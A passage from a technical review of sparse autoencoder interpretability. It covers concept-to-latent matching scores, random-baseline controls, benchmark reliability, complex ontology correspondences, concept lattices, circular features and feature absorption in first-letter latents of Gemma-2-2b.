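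The sample matters just as much. Many tests use equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which inflates the scores of broad latents. At a threshold of zero, the Romance-language latent fires on 1,200 of the 9,600 tokens that are not French, or one in eight. In a balanced test with 400 French tokens and 400 others, it would fire on only about 50 of the others. Its precision would rise from 0.25 to 0.89 and its F1 from 0.40 to 0.94, while the French-recipe latent's F1 would stay at 0.40. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap in practice. A rule describing the firing set of one latent in Gemma-2-2b scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 on the model's whole vocabulary was 0.55.

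### From concept to latent, and back

To monitor a concept, a researcher searches the dictionary for the latent that matches it best. To find out what a latent represents, she searches a list of concepts for the best description. F1 for a given pair is the same in both directions, but the latent that best matches a concept may have a higher F1 with a different concept.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a latent that fires on pictures of tigers and cars. Suppose it fires on all 100 tigers and all 300 cars in a collection and on nothing else. Its F1 is then 0.40 for "tiger" and 0.86 for "car". If no other latent scores above 0.40 for "tiger", this one is the best latent for "tiger", even though the best concept for the latent is "car". If a researcher used it to monitor tigers in this collection, 75% of the pictures it flagged would be of cars.

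This happened often in their experiments. On artificial data with overlapping concepts, they chose the best latent for each concept (or the best group of latents that fire together), then looked for the concept that best described that choice. The result differed from the starting concept at least 80% of the time for concepts whose learned region also contained another whole concept, but less than 5% of the time for the contained concepts. They also studied 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2b, using concepts defined by the spelling of words. For each concept, they chose the latent with the smallest firing set that still covered 70% of the concept. Only 0.3% of concepts led to a latent that led back to the same concept. The 70% rule excludes latents much narrower than the concept, so the figure might be higher with a different rule, but the result is still a good reason to record the two directions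 on separate lines.

Some tools match concepts to latents by comparing words instead of checking which inputs make each latent fire. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) retrieves every latent whose automatically written description has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the concept's name. Searches for "fox" kept returning latents about Fox News. Databases have the same kind of naming mismatch. Comparing the inputs that make each latent fire with actual mentions of foxes would expose it.

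### Meaningless directions can score well

A researcher who finds a latent with a convincing description and a high score still needs to know how well a direction with no special meaning would have scored.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) represented each sentence by 768 numbers from the last layer of BERT, an early Google language model. They took the ten sentences with the highest values on a neuron, or along a random direction, and asked annotators to look for a pattern. The annotators did not know whether they were seeing top sentences or ten sentences drawn at random. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of neurons, 82% of random directions and 14% of random sets of sentences.

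The samples were small (25 neurons, 33 random directions and 29 random sets), so the study cannot rule out a moderate difference between neurons and random directions. But both differed from the random sets by too much to be due to sampling error.

The patterns were real properties of the sentences, but they didn't generalize to other text. In questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to the meanings of songs. Its top sentences in Wikipedia were about events on particular dates, and those in novels described people handling documents and other objects. Across four collections of text, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns.

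Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to come from the same cluster and have something in common. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the cluster furthest along a given direction differs between collections. They did find some directions along which particular words became steadily more or less common in all four collections, so some directions may still have a stable meaning.

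Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have the same problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on language models with randomized weights. A second language model wrote a description of each latent and then used it to judge which tokens the latent fired on. In many settings, especially in the larger models, these descriptions did about as well as those for trained models. The latents of the random models mostly fired on one or a few specific tokens. A description like "the word 'however'" can be accurate for such a latent, but it doesn't describe anything the model learned.

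In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and instead built three versions of the SAE with part of it fixed at random values.

- With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions stay random and only the encoder learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but only while its cosine similarity with its random starting point stays at 0.8 or above.
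- With a frozen encoder, the pattern that determines which inputs activate each latent stays random, and training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

On Gemma-2-2b, the random versions scored 0.87 for description accuracy, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 for detecting a concept with a single latent, compared with 0.72 for the trained SAEs, and 0.73 for editing facts by changing latents, compared with 0.72.

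These headline figures make the random versions look slightly better than they are. The detection score comes from the version with the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one, so no single random version matched the fully trained SAEs on every test. Across several layers and models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on detection and 20 of 30 on editing. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment of SAEs.

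The frozen encoder is the most relevant version for firing sets, because the other two still learn when each latent should fire. In one typical comparison, its best single latents detected concepts with 64% accuracy, compared with 72% for the fully trained SAE and 50% for guessing. Random firing patterns therefore achieved about 60% of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing.

One explanation is that some of the dictionary's 73,728 latents will match a concept by luck, but independent chance alone would produce only low scores. If each latent fired on 100 tokens drawn independently from the 10,000, the best would typically hit only about 14 of the 400 French ones, for an F1 of about 0.06. Random directions do much better because similar texts have similar activations, so a random direction often picks out a whole cluster. Shuffling the labels is therefore too easy a control for a latent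 to pass, because it breaks the link between labels and clusters that random directions benefit from.

### How reliable are the benchmarks?

Researchers often compare SAEs using SAEBench, the standard collection of tests. Chanin (2026) audited it in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checking whether a test gives the same SAE the same score twice, whether scores rise as an SAE trains, and whether scores track the true quality of SAEs trained on artificial data with known features.

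He first scored one SAE five times, changing only the random seed of the test. On the standard test of detection with a single latent, two scores from single runs must differ by at least 0.035 to be reliably different. Korznikov and colleagues found a gap of only 0.03 on this kind of test, so one run of each SAE could not have settled whether training helped. A newer version of the test, with 113 datasets instead of 5, needs a difference of only 0.004.

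Two of the tests, SCR and TPP, failed badly. Both switch off selected latents and measure the effect on a classifier. At some settings, their scores fell as the SAE trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. On the artificial data, Chanin also scored a perfect dictionary, with the true features and their exact activations. Its SCR score was lower than those of 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. He recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

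Detecting concepts from a few latents was the most reliable approach, but it cannot replace F1. On the artificial data, its ranking of SAEs agreed fairly well with how closely the latents' directions matched the true features (a rank correlation of 0.70 for single latents) and less well with how accurately the latents fired (0.31). The classifier learns its own threshold for each latent, so it does not penalize a latent for firing weakly on many inputs outside the concept. The test also barely distinguished between SAEs once it used 16 latents. Almost every trained SAE then detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although the average similarity between the latents' directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

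### Controls for a credible score

Before a researcher enters a relation in the record, she should be able to supply the following.

- **A score on fresh text.** She should choose the latent, the threshold and the description on one set of texts and compute precision and recall on another. The best of 70,000 candidates will look better on the text that selected it than anywhere else.
- **Natural frequencies and several kinds of text.** If she uses a balanced test, she should correct the precision for how rare the concept really is. If the relation changes between novels and Wikipedia, the entry should name the kind of text to which it applies.
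- **Inputs at every level of activation.** The sample should include weak activations and tokens on which the latent is silent, since the top examples alone cannot reveal low recall.
- **Random directions.** Korznikov and colleagues advise training all three partly random versions on the same data and with the same settings, then comparing the gap on each test separately. For a firing set, the frozen encoder is the minimum. She should search its latents as thoroughly as the real ones, because comparing the best real latent with an average random one would be unfair.
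- **A network with random weights.** If an SAE trained on one has an equally good latent for the concept, the match may reflect only which tokens are in the text.
- **Concepts that should fail.** Chanin included features too rare for the SAE to have learned. In a real model nobody knows which features those are, but an arbitrary set of words with the same total frequency as the concept can serve as a substitute.
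- **Repeated runs.** She should repeat the scoring with several seeds and treat any difference smaller than the usual variation between runs as a tie.

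## Describing a concept with several features

If no single latent matches a concept well, a combination of latents may. In the earlier example, 400 of 10,000 tokens are French, and one latent fires on all 1,600 tokens of Romance languages. Suppose a second latent fires on 380 of the French tokens, 100 other Romance tokens and 1,000 tokens of unrelated languages. Each latent has an F1 of only 0.40 for "French text". But the two fire together on 480 tokens, 380 of them French, so the expression "both latents fire" has an F1 of 0.86.

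This is a complex correspondence, and ontology researchers have argued since the late 1990s that alignments need them.

### Expressions in place of terms

Thiéblin, Cheatham and colleagues (2020), in *A consensual dataset for complex ontology matching evaluation*, give the example of an ontology with a class for the members of IRIT, a computer science laboratory in Toulouse. The other ontology has no such class, but it has a class of researchers and a relation that links people to laboratories. The correspondence is

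$$\text{IRIT\_Member} \;\equiv\; \text{Researcher} \,\sqcap\, \exists\,\text{belongsToLab}.\{\text{IRIT}\}$$

The symbol $\sqcap$ means "and", and the part after it covers everything that belongs to the laboratory IRIT. So a member of IRIT is a researcher who belongs to IRIT.

This formula uses two of the four main constructions. The examples of unions and unit conversion below come from *Ontology Matching with Knowledge Rules* (Jiang, Lowd and Dou, 2015).

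| Construction | Example from ontologies | Counterpart for latents |
|---|---|---|
| Union | A graduate student is a PhD student or a master's student | At least one of several latents fires |
| Intersection | An IRIT member is a researcher and belongs to IRIT | All of several latents fire |
| Restriction | An accepted paper is one that somebody accepted | None, since a dictionary of latents has no relations like "accepted by" |
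| Value transformation | A full name is the first name followed by the last name; a height in metres is a fixed multiple of the height in inches | A calculation on the latents' values |

The number of possible expressions is unlimited, so every matching program has to narrow its search. Jiang and colleagues consider only expressions that already occur in the ontologies' definitions or in rules about the domain. Some programs look for fixed patterns. To match "accepted paper", for example, a program can look for a relation that applies to papers and leads to a class with a similar name. It would find "has decision", which leads to "acceptance", and propose that an accepted paper is a paper whose decision is an acceptance.

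Column names don't help match two basketball databases if one uses "height" and "weight" and the other uses "h" and "w". Jiang and colleagues compare rules instead. In one of their databases, players over 81 inches and 245 pounds are usually centers, and in the other, players over 2.06 metres and 112.5 kilograms usually are. The two rules have the same form, which is evidence that the columns correspond, and the thresholds give a rough estimate of the unit conversion.

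Another approach compares the items that two expressions describe, much as researchers compare the inputs that make a latent fire with the instances of a concept. If the places whose country is Spain in one database are the same places that have country code "ES" in the other, the two expressions probably match.

Recent programs use language models, often by turning each term into a vector and pairing terms with similar vectors. *Improving LLM-based Ontology Matching with fine-tuning on synthetic data* (2025) points out that similarity is not enough when a term matches a particular combination of other terms, because the ontology rarely states the rule for combining them. *Results of CMatch in OAEI 2025* (Sousa, Lima and Trojahn, 2025) describes a program that uses a language model to write the expressions. It names the explosion in the number of candidates as one of the two main difficulties.

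### How well automatic matching works

The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) compares matching programs every year, and complex correspondences are common in its test data. According to OAEI's *Complex track* (2026), experts who aligned three ontologies about organizing conferences recorded 78 one-to-one correspondences and 79 with several items on one side.

Programs still find very few complex correspondences. Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues (2025) report in *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* that 20 programs took part in that year's campaign, but only two entered the complex track. Matcha was the only entrant on the conference ontologies, and none of its complex correspondences was correct. In the same campaign, Matcha had an F1 of 0.94 for one-to-one matches between human and mouse anatomy.

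The failure was partly due to formatting, because some of Matcha's expressions intersected a class directly with a relation, which the required file format does not allow. Matcha scored between 0.40 and 0.59 on the conference ontologies under a more lenient measure, which counts the edits needed to turn the program's answer into the experts' answer. However, that measure also gives credit for one-to-one matches, and OAEI (2025) suggests that Matcha scored well because it produced so many of them. On a geoscience dataset, a program from 2020 still had the best result.

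The largest test used biomedical definitions that combine terms from several ontologies. OAEI sorted Matcha's answers by whether they contained the right terms, regardless of how Matcha had combined them. About 19% had exactly the right terms, 46% had some overlap with them and 35% had none. So even choosing the terms for an expression is difficult, and in this test people had already named and documented every term.

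### Logical formulas for neurons

Early interpretability work combined human concepts to describe a learned feature. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas searched for a formula that described the inputs on which a neuron was highly active (its firing set). Each formula joined labelled concepts with "and", "or" and "not", and was scored by its IoU with the firing set. The search began with the highest-scoring single concepts, extended each by one more concept, kept the highest-scoring results and repeated. For one neuron in an image model, it produced the description "(water or river) and not blue".

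Many neurons in the image model had coherent, fairly abstract descriptions, while the descriptions of others were lists of unrelated things. In a model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, the formulas showed that some neurons relied on shallow cues, such as particular words.

An "or" in such a formula may mean either that the neuron is polysemantic or that people lack a word for what it detects. Zhang and colleagues cite Nick Cammarata's 2026 argument that the neuron for cat faces and car fronts in Inception v1 detects one shape that both have, which would make "cat or car" a clumsy description of that shape.

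Later work has also started from one human concept and looked for an expression that combines several of the model's latents to identify it.

### When a combination can pick out a concept

Zhang and colleagues give the most complete theory of how several features can describe one concept. They define a unit as a group of latents that fires only when every latent in it fires. A latent in a ReLU SAE fires whenever a weighted sum of the neurons' activations exceeds a fixed threshold, so it fires for all activations on one side of a flat boundary. A unit fires in the region where its latents' sides overlap.

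Suppose a network places cold, mild and hot weather at 0, 20 and 40 on a line. A latent that fires above 30 separates hot weather from the rest. No single latent can separate mild weather, because it has other points on both sides, but a latent that fires above 10 and another that fires below 30 fire together only for mild weather. No single latent can separate "extreme weather", meaning cold or hot, because any latent that fires at both 0 and 40 also fires at 20.

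The general rule uses the convex hull of a set, which is the smallest region that contains the set and every straight segment between points in the region. If $C$ is the concept's inputs and $D$ is all the other inputs in a finite dataset, then suitable latents can exist exactly when

$$\text{one latent:}\;\; \mathrm{Conv}(C)\cap \mathrm{Conv}(D)=\varnothing \qquad\qquad \text{several latents:}\;\; \mathrm{Conv}(C)\cap D=\varnothing$$

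The second condition is easier to meet. Any latent that fires on all of $C$ also fires on its whole convex hull, so no unit can exclude an input inside the hull. But a flat boundary can exclude any single input outside the hull, and different latents can exclude different inputs. A polysemantic latent can therefore be useful in a unit, because it may fire on many unrelated things and still exclude exactly the inputs outside $C$ that the other latents all fire on.

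Units combine features only with "and". Describing extreme weather requires either a union or a negation ("not mild"), and Mu and Andreas's formulas allow both.

Both conditions only concern inputs in the dataset. A unit that separates one kind of fish from nine other classes might still fire on a class that the dataset lacks. Zhang and colleagues therefore define a stricter standard, approximation, which also counts errors in parts of activation space that contain no data. More latents fit a smooth convex region more closely, because each one adds a flat face. For $m$ latents in $r$ dimensions, their bound on the remaining error is proportional to $m^{-2/(r-1)}$. Halving the bound takes twice as many latents in three dimensions and 32 times as many in eleven.

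They also count the combinations. If every concept has its own set of at most $k_c$ latents from a dictionary of $d$, the number of concepts is at most

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k_c}\binom{d}{j}$$

A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million sets of one or two latents, and over 700 billion sets of up to three. Many of these sets are useless because their latents never fire together or because they fire on the same inputs as another set. In a TopK SAE, a set of more than $k$ latents can never fire together.

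All of this describes latents that could exist. Training may not produce them.

### Experiments on points, pictures and reviews

Zhang and colleagues tested trained SAEs using a simple method to combine latents into units. For each concept, they ranked the latents by individual F1 score, then required the top two to fire together, then the top three, and so on.

The artificial data were clusters of points in a plane. For a cluster surrounded by others, the F1 of a ReLU SAE rose from 0.405 with one latent to 0.887 with seven. The F1 of a TopK SAE rose from 0.441 with one latent to 0.958 with three. These figures are from the best of ten seeds because the aim was to show what is possible, not what is typical. A cluster at the edge needs only one latent in principle, and some SAEs had a latent with a perfect score for it. In another SAE, the best latent for that cluster scored only 0.475, but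 three together scored 0.996. So the need for several latents can come from the dictionary rather than the concept.

A similar case appeared in the picture experiment, which used ten classes of photographs and DINOv3, a Meta model that turns images into vectors. A linear classifier separated the tench, a freshwater fish, more easily than any other class. Yet in one ReLU SAE, the best single latent for tench had an F1 of 0.446, and five latents together had 0.768. A direction that separated the class well existed, but the SAE had not learned it.

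Gains were smaller for sentences from Yelp reviews, where the concept was the star rating. For one-star reviews, using three latents raised F1 from 0.541 to 0.590. Each sentence was labeled with the rating of its whole review, so "The parking was free" counts as a one-star sentence if the reviewer hated the food, and no combination of latents can predict such labels well.

Adding latents to a unit doesn't always help, because each new latent excludes some inputs that belong to the class along with some that don't. In very sparse SAEs, different latents tend to cover different parts of a class, so requiring two of them to fire immediately lowers recall. In dense SAEs, the latents are broad and overlap heavily, so it can take many of them to narrow the unit to the class. The best number of latents per unit therefore rose with the average number of active latents (rank correlation of about 0.8).

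Combining several latents looks less necessary when TopK SAEs are considered alongside ReLU SAEs. With ReLU SAEs alone, 13 of the 15 picture and review concepts had their best score with several latents. Across both kinds of SAE, 12 of the 15 had their best score with a single TopK latent.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the competition between latents in a TopK SAE, which adds boundaries to the region where each one fires. The researcher records one latent, but it behaves like the compound expression "this latent's score is positive, and fewer than $k$ others are higher". Her mapping is simpler because the complexity has moved into the SAE, which is a good tradeoff if she only wants to detect a concept.

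Units may be more useful for concepts that were missing from the SAE's training data. When Zhang and colleagues left the tench pictures out of training, combinations of the remaining latents could still partly detect those pictures.

### A lattice of inputs and latents

A researcher who allows combinations of features needs a way to see which concepts a given dictionary can express. Zhang and colleagues use formal concept analysis, an older mathematical method for tables of objects and attributes. Here is an invented table with four inputs and three latents.

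| Input | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | fires | fires | fires |
| Lyon | fires | fires | – |
| Berlin | – | fires | fires |
| Seine | fires | – | – |

Latent 1 seems to be about France, latent 2 about cities and latent 3 about capitals. To look up a concept, the researcher lists the latents that fire on all of its inputs, then finds every input on which all of those latents fire. For "French city", the inputs are Paris and Lyon, and the shared latents are 1 and 2. These two latents fire together only on Paris and Lyon, so the dictionary can express the concept exactly.

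"German city" is different because its only input, Berlin, activates latents 2 and 3, which also fire together on Paris. The closest description that includes Berlin is "capital city". Someone who chooses a unit for "German city" and then asks what that unit means will get the answer "capital city".

Repeating this for every set of inputs gives six distinct pairs of an input set and a latent set. These pairs, ordered from broad to narrow, form the concept lattice. "France" and "city" are both above "French city", and "French city" and "capital city" are both above "Paris". In a lattice, unlike in a tree, a node can have several parents.

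Zhang and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data with overlapping clusters. In the sparsest SAEs, which had about two active latents per input, 59% of concepts (ReLU) and 76% (TopK) had the same description as another concept. With about 64 active latents, roughly three quarters of concepts had a description that did not fully contain any other concept. The lattice also predicted errors. When the unit chosen for one concept matched another concept better, the other concept was usually the one with the largest share of its inputs inside the first concept's description.

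A hierarchy in the lattice does not always reflect a hierarchy of meaning. No cluster was a parent or child of another, but the lattice still placed some above others. The descriptions of inner clusters covered over 90% of their outer neighbours, while those of outer clusters covered only about 70% of their inner neighbours. This difference came from the positions of the clusters and the shape of the regions where latents fire.

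They also tried the method on SAEs for Gemma-2-2b. For each latent, they found the smallest other latent that covered 70% of its tokens. When that broader latent fired on under 1% of all tokens, it represented a more general concept in 70% of cases. For example, a latent for news media covered latents for Reuters and CNN. But for 87% of latents, the broader latent fired on at least 1% of all tokens.

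For pairs of latents that fire together, a simple rule described 31% of the joint firing sets well. In one pair, one latent fired on forms of "add" and the other on verbs about sorting, and both fired on "add", "insert" and "delete". People would recognise these as editing commands, though neither latent picks them out alone. Other pairs had no evident meaning, even when their latents fired together 18 times as often as expected by chance.

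### Concepts that form a curve

Separate yes-or-no latents do not record the linear order of years or the cyclic order of the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that language models place the days of the week around one circle and the months around another.

To see how latents could represent the circle, suppose the day corresponds to an angle $\theta$ and the activation vector lies at $(2+\cos\theta,\; 2+\sin\theta)$ in some plane.

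- Two perpendicular latents can span the circle. Both are active on every day, with values between 1 and 3, and together the values identify the day.
- Seven latents can tile the circle, each one active only near its own day. This is possible because a straight line can cut any one point of a circle off from the others.

The scores described earlier only work for the second arrangement. A tiling latent can have an F1 of 1 for "Tuesday", but a spanning latent fires on all seven days. If the days are equally common, its F1 is 0.25 for each of them, and a researcher would probably discard it. Its correspondence with the day is a value transformation, like the conversion from inches to metres. Recovering it requires calculating the angle from both latents' values.

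In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked at which arrangement SAEs learn. (A manifold here is a curve or curved surface in activation space.) They first made artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, and trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on sums of a few shapes at a time. Small groups of latents spanned the shapes best when $k$, the number of latents active at once, was about 4. With more active latents, the SAEs spread each shape over many partly redundant latents, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution.

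They then trained five kinds of SAE on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, where they had found curved arrangements for days, years, ages, temperatures and colours. None of the SAEs represented these concepts with a compact group of latents. The reconstruction of a curve kept improving as more latents were included, well past the number enough to span it, as expected from dilution. Individual latents mostly covered short, overlapping stretches of a curve.

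Years are an exception to the idea of one stretch per latent. Most of the SAEs had some latents that carried information about the decade and others that were active for years ending in a particular digit. One could then describe 1987 as the intersection of a latent for the eighties and one for years ending in 7. This description fits the way people write years better than it fits a smooth timeline.

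### Is a circle one feature or seven?

Researchers disagree about whether the circle of days is one feature. If each feature is a single direction, as is usually assumed, the days could be seven separate features whose directions happen to form a ring. Engels and colleagues argued that the circle is one irreducible two-dimensional feature, meaning that it cannot be split either into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. They also found that models use the circle to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and that changing the position represented on the circle affected the models' answers.

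The day latents would appear whether the model had seven separate features or a single circle that the SAE tiles, so they can't distinguish the two. Bhalla and colleagues add that moving activations gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changes the model's predictions smoothly. This is fairly weak evidence for a circle, since a network's outputs change continuously along almost any path. A stricter test would move activations from "Wednesday" to "Friday" both around the circle and in a straight line. If the circle matters, the path around it should pass through "Thursday" more clearly than the straight path does.

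The choice between a separate entry for each day of the week and one entry for the whole group can depend on the use, as with "salary" and "income". Seven separate entries are enough to detect mentions of Tuesday. To explain how the model counts days, the researcher needs a group entry that also records the order of the days.

### Finding the groups

Engels and colleagues looked for groups by clustering latents with similar directions, but Bhalla and colleagues explain why this can fail. Latents that span a curve may be perpendicular, like the two in the example above, and so have a cosine similarity of zero. Latents that tile distant stretches of a curve can also point in quite different directions. Similarity is therefore a poor guide to which latents belong in one expression, as it is for the vectors for ontology terms.

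Counting how often latents fire together works better, but it has problems of its own. Latents that are active on nearly everything fire together with everything, and two concepts may co-occur merely because people write about them in the same passages. To correct for this, Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They set $s_i$ to 1 if latent $i$ is active and to −1 if it is not, and fit

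$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The numbers $h_i$ account for how often each latent is active. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between two latents after controlling for all the others. Latents that span a curve tend to have positive couplings because they fire together. Those that tile it have negative couplings because one latent's firing makes the others less likely to fire. A strong coupling of either sign therefore suggests that two latents belong to the same group.

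In a test with colours, days and temperatures, these couplings clearly separated the three groups, as did the probability that one latent fires given that another does, but cosine similarity did not. The test used only three latents per concept, so it is weak evidence of accuracy across a dictionary of many thousands. On a full dictionary, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour, political leaning and the degree of measurement error in scientific text. Even so, Bhalla and colleagues call grouping latents after training an unreliable workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the pattern less clear.

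The alternative is to build the dictionary from groups from the start. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries made of blocks, each with several directions. In two of their three versions, the dictionary keeps the $k$ blocks with the largest overall activation and lets the values inside each block vary freely. On artificial data with known shapes, single blocks accounted for 93% to 97% of the variance in a shape's contribution. The comparable figure for a TopK SAE was about 53%. In image models, the blocks typically used two to four dimensions. Researchers who start with blocks don't have to guess which latents belong together, but they still have to work out what the positions inside each block mean.

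### Combinations that fit by chance

The more expressions a researcher tries, the more likely one is to fit the data by luck. For example, she might have 20 labelled inputs, 10 of which belong to the concept, and a dictionary of 16,384 latents that have nothing to do with the concept and each fire independently on half of all inputs. The table shows how many units she should expect to match all 20 labels.

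| Latents in the unit | Candidate units | Expected perfect matches by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,384 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 134 million | 7 |
| 3 | 733 billion | 180 |

A perfect score would be good evidence for a single latent here but worthless for a pair, since she should expect about seven perfect pairs by chance. The exact numbers would differ for real latents, which fire much less often and are not independent, but the number of candidates grows just as fast.

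The convex-hull conditions have a related weakness in that even random labels would satisfy them on a small dataset. In a space of 768 dimensions, like the one in the picture experiment, a flat boundary can separate up to 769 points in general position, however they are labeled. Finding that some latent could separate a concept is therefore informative only when there are many more examples than dimensions.

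Zhang and colleagues largely avoided the first problem because they ranked the latents and so had at most 20 units to try per concept on the real data. However, they appear to have picked the best size using the same test data they used for the final score. With so few sizes to choose from, this probably explains little of the rise from 0.446 to 0.768 for tench, but it could matter more for a small gain like the one for one-star reviews.

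A safer procedure is to divide the labelled inputs into three parts. The researcher uses the first to choose the latents, the second to choose how many to combine and whether to join them with "and" or "or", and the third only once, for the final score. She should also search for combinations in the SAE with a frozen random encoder, to compare the best trained pair with the best random one.

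## A worked example: features for the first letters of words

When a latent matches "French text" poorly, the cause may be the labels, because people can disagree about what counts as French. Spelling avoids this problem because a short program can check whether a word begins with "s", and every word that begins with "st" also begins with "s". If no latent matches "begins with s", the cause is therefore not the labels.

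### The latent for S misses "short"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues looked for first-letter latents in Gemma-2-2b in *A is for Absorption* (2024). A language model receives each token as a number, not as a string of letters, so it has to learn how its tokens are spelled. The researchers gave the model a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the activation vector at that word.

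For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a classifier that compares a weighted sum of the neurons' activations with a threshold. The probe's weights form a direction, so they could look for the latent with the most similar encoder direction. One or two latents usually stood out clearly. Choosing the single latent that best classified the words gave nearly the same results.

The latents were less accurate than the probes in every SAE tested. Letter latents tended to have high precision but low recall in SAEs with few active latents, and low precision but high recall in SAEs with many.

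In one SAE from layer 3, the best latent for S was number 6510, with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most tokens that begin with s, and anyone who read its top examples would label it "begins with s". But it doesn't fire on "short", even though the probe classifies that word correctly and Gemma can spell it. Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", is active instead.

Latent 1085 points only slightly in the S direction. Its cosine similarity with the probe is 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. However, its activation is about five times as large, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

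To find out whether Gemma uses that contribution, Chanin and colleagues set one latent at a time to zero and measured how far the model's score for "S" fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Removing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they removed only the S direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, the latent no longer had a significant effect. The latent for "short" had taken over signalling the first letter, which Chanin and colleagues call absorption.

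A database would have the same defect if clerks saved time by leaving "phone" blank whenever they filled in "home phone". A search for customers with a phone number would miss some of them, but all the records it returned would look correct. A researcher has to find a latent's exceptions from its activations, unlike an engineer who could ask the clerks about their habit.

### Why training favours absorption

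Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the training loss in a simple case with two latents. Let $f_1$ be the direction for "begins with s" and $f_2$ the direction for "short". Both have length one, and they are perpendicular. The activation vector is $f_1 + f_2$ for "short" and $f_1$ for any other S word. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction | Activation on another S word | Activation on "short" |
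|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ | 1 | $1-\delta$ |
| Latent 2 | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ | 0 | 1 |

With $\delta = 0$, each latent represents one feature. With $\delta = 1$, latent 1 is off for "short" and latent 2 supplies both directions. The reconstruction of "short" is perfect for every value in between:

$$(1-\delta)\,f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

The reconstruction error therefore gives no reason to prefer one $\delta$ to another, but the sparsity penalty does. If "short" appears with probability $p_{11}$ and other S words with probability $p_{10}$, the average sum of the activations is

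$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

Suppose $p_{11} = 0.1$ and $p_{10} = 0.3$. The sum falls from 0.5 without absorption to 0.4 with full absorption, so training pushes $\delta$ towards 1.

The proof allows latent 2's decoder direction to have a length greater than one. If every direction must have length one, as in the SAE described earlier, latent 2 needs a larger activation to compensate, and the sum falls only to about 0.44, which is still lower than without absorption.

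None of this requires superposition as Shi and colleagues define it, because the two feature directions are perpendicular. A network with more dimensions would have the same problem. But the latents' decoder directions do overlap, with a cosine similarity of about 0.71 under full absorption, so a researcher who looked only at the latents could wrongly conclude that the network's own features overlap.

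Chanin and colleagues also trained small SAEs on artificial data with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, absorption affected only those two. A TopK-style SAE has no L1 penalty but still showed absorption, because turning off the general latent lets another latent activate in its place.

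Absorption can also be partial. When the general feature varied in strength, its latent could still be weakly active alongside the specific one. The general latent's activation was 0.22 when the feature's strength was 1.00, 0.12 at 0.90, and zero at 0.75. The specific latent supplies a fixed amount of the general direction, and the general latent makes up the difference.

The word has a second meaning in *HiPACE* (2026), where absorption is the replacement of several specific latents (apple, banana, pear) by one for the whole family (fruit). If $k$ members of the family are active at once and each adds detail of size $\alpha$, the single family latent becomes the cheaper description once the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ exceeds

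$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For two active members with $\alpha = 0.5$, that threshold is 0.5. In this case the general latent remains and the specific ones disappear, but this again happens because the sparsity penalty favors the shorter description.

### Measuring it

A letter latent can miss a word for reasons other than absorption, so counting misses is not enough to measure absorption. Chanin and colleagues instead calculate an absorption rate in four steps.

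1. Find the latents for a letter. If adding a second latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, count both. One SAE, for example, had separate latents for lowercase "l" and capital "L", which is harmless splitting.
2. Collect the tokens on which none of these latents fires but which the probe classifies correctly.
3. Estimate the effect of removing each active latent on those tokens. Count the token as absorbed if one latent's effect exceeds all others by a clear margin and its direction has some similarity to the probe.
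4. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

Every SAE tested showed absorption, including SAEs for two other small language models, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. The measure is conservative because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the feature together. It also fails after layer 17 of Gemma, because the model has already copied the letter to the position where it produces its answer, so changing the original word no longer has much effect.

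Zhang and colleagues repeated the measurement with 36 SAEs from layer 12 of the same model. Instead of using the removal test, they required another latent to supply at least 40% of the activation vector's component along the probe direction. In TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents, the average absorption rate was 22% to 32% when 20 to 40 latents were active. In every TopK SAE with 160 or more active latents, it was at most 2.4%.

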